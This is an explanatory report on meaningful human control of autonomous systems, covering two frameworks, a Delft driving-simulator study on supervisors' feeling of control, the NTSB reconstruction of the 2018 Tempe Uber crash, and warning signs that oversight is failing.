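3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
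4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property includes the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. For instance, a driver may have the final say over a car, but she cannot use that authority if she has lost track of the traffic or her driving skills have faded.

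The links in the fourth property must work in both directions. People who make morally important decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to trace an accident back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people to log decisions about design, use and policy. They acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

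Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four is not sufficient. This may be too strict. They want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation, which would rule out Wood's tightly limited drone that nobody can recall, even if it meets the tracking and tracing conditions. The properties also come in degrees, and they do not say how much of each is enough. The properties are more useful as a list of evidence to ask for than as a pass-or-fail test.

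#### Calvert's map of control

The person who can correct a fault may be far from the robot. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) maps everyone and everything that can influence an autonomous system by how close they are to its operation. The machine and its user are at the centre, and a remote supervisor is at the edge of this inner group. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals would be at this edge. Designers, trainers and the operating environment are further out, followed by regulators, government and society.

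Calvert's procedure has five steps:

1. List the parts of the whole system, including people and organisations, and mark each as near to the machine's operation or distant from it.
2. Establish who can control the machine directly, and how they could improve.
3. Establish who can influence its design, testing and rules from a distance, and how they could make changes.
4. Follow the chain of control from these people to the machine, checking their knowledge and ability and whether there is a backup.
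5. Identify the human intentions and reasons to which the machine should respond, and plan how to evaluate whether it does.

On a hospital ward, this might reveal that nurses see the robot ignore quiet refusals, but only the manufacturer can adjust its speech recognition and nobody passes on the nurses' complaints. Calvert's own healthcare example is software that suggests diagnoses. The hospital has to establish whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. A physician approves each diagnosis before treatment, and the software alerts her when its confidence is low.

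Calvert distinguishes two ways control can improve. The user and the machine can learn from experience, or someone further away can deliberately change the software, the training or the law.

The framework is better suited to tracing than to tracking. Calvert says that tracking is harder to capture because people have to define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. An inspector can use the map to see whom to interview, but she still has to test the robot against each norm.

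### Why feeling in control is not enough

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment that casts doubt on testing supervision by asking supervisors whether they feel in control. Researchers in Delft put 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a constant 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer.

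Each driver completed one manual trial and eight automated ones. In four of the automated trials, the driver and the automation steered together. In the other four, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have crashed unless the driver intervened. After each trial, drivers rated their control, responsibility and understanding of the car, among other things, from 1 to 10.

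When drivers shared the steering continuously, they reacted faster to the failure, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a larger safety margin. But their ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. Of 15 predicted relationships between the two, the data confirmed only one: drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The car was following a recorded path and had no ability to understand them.

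Later reactions were associated with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that reacting late requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Whatever the cause, a driver's feeling of control would have been a bad reason to trust her to react quickly.

The sample was small and most of the drivers had similar backgrounds, so the researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated trial. A supervisor whose robot has worked perfectly for six months is likely to pay less attention.

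A better test is to insert wrong proposals among correct ones in a safe exercise and count how many the supervisor catches. If she catches all of 60 independent errors, the 3/*n* calculation supports a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. The exercise should look like ordinary work and include long quiet periods, when her attention is most likely to drift.

### Investigating a breach: the Tempe crash

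When a robot or a person breaches a norm, investigators have to establish which norm it was, why the breach happened, and which human decisions led to it. They should save the records before anyone updates the software, then replay the scene, changing one fact at a time. Other robots with the same software may need to stop until the cause is clear.

The Tempe crash shows why one answer may not be enough. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and cameras.

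| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed her classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
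| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Handed over control at 39 mph | Took the steering wheel |

#### Why the car did not stop

The car's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not correctly predict that she would cross its path. Testing the car with the same person first at a crosswalk and then in the middle of the block might well have shown that it mishandled pedestrians away from crosswalks.

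Uber's engineers had also chosen the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If full braking could not prevent a crash, the software was not designed to brake hard to make the crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

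#### Why the operator did not intervene

The operator had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found no problem with her experience or her knowledge of the system. She therefore seems to have had the ability and authority to intervene but did not use them, so it is hard to call her simply a scapegoat.

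Her inattention was nevertheless predictable. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved but rarely did, and the company had removed the second operator from its test cars, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

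#### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame. It recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and check whether the companies' plans include adequate monitoring of operators.

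In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and only the operator faced criminal charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

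By the tracking condition, the car was not under control when pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk. The death can be traced to the operator, who knew her job and neglected it, and to the people at Uber who designed the delay and failed to supervise her. Convicting one person does not show that nobody else had a duty to prevent the death.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's movement history when it reclassified the object, and could brake as hard as its limits allowed to make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems available. These changes addressed specific faults, but an inspector would still have to repeat the trials with the new software and test whether operators watched the road.

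### Signs that control is failing

A supervisor who approves every proposal may not be checking them. Suppose about one in 100 of a robot's proposals is wrong, and its supervisor has approved the last 1,000. She has almost certainly approved some wrong ones, probably about ten. If nobody knows the robot's error rate, she may instead have approved everything because the robot made no mistakes. Testers can help distinguish the two explanations by planting wrong proposals and seeing whether she rejects them.

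A robot can have a good average compliance rate and still breach one norm every time, as did the car that never stopped for school buses. A test report should therefore give the number of times each norm applied and the number of times the robot breached it, with separate figures for groups such as patients who cannot speak.

Missing records are a warning sign even when nobody has reported a breach. Investigators need to know which software version was running, what the sensors detected, when an alert sounded, what the supervisor saw and did, and who had approved the settings. Constant recording at home would violate a patient's privacy, so the robot might keep only the last few minutes and save them after a fall, a refusal or an alarm. But if it saves nothing when it ignores a refusal, the hospital will count no ignored refusals even though they occurred.
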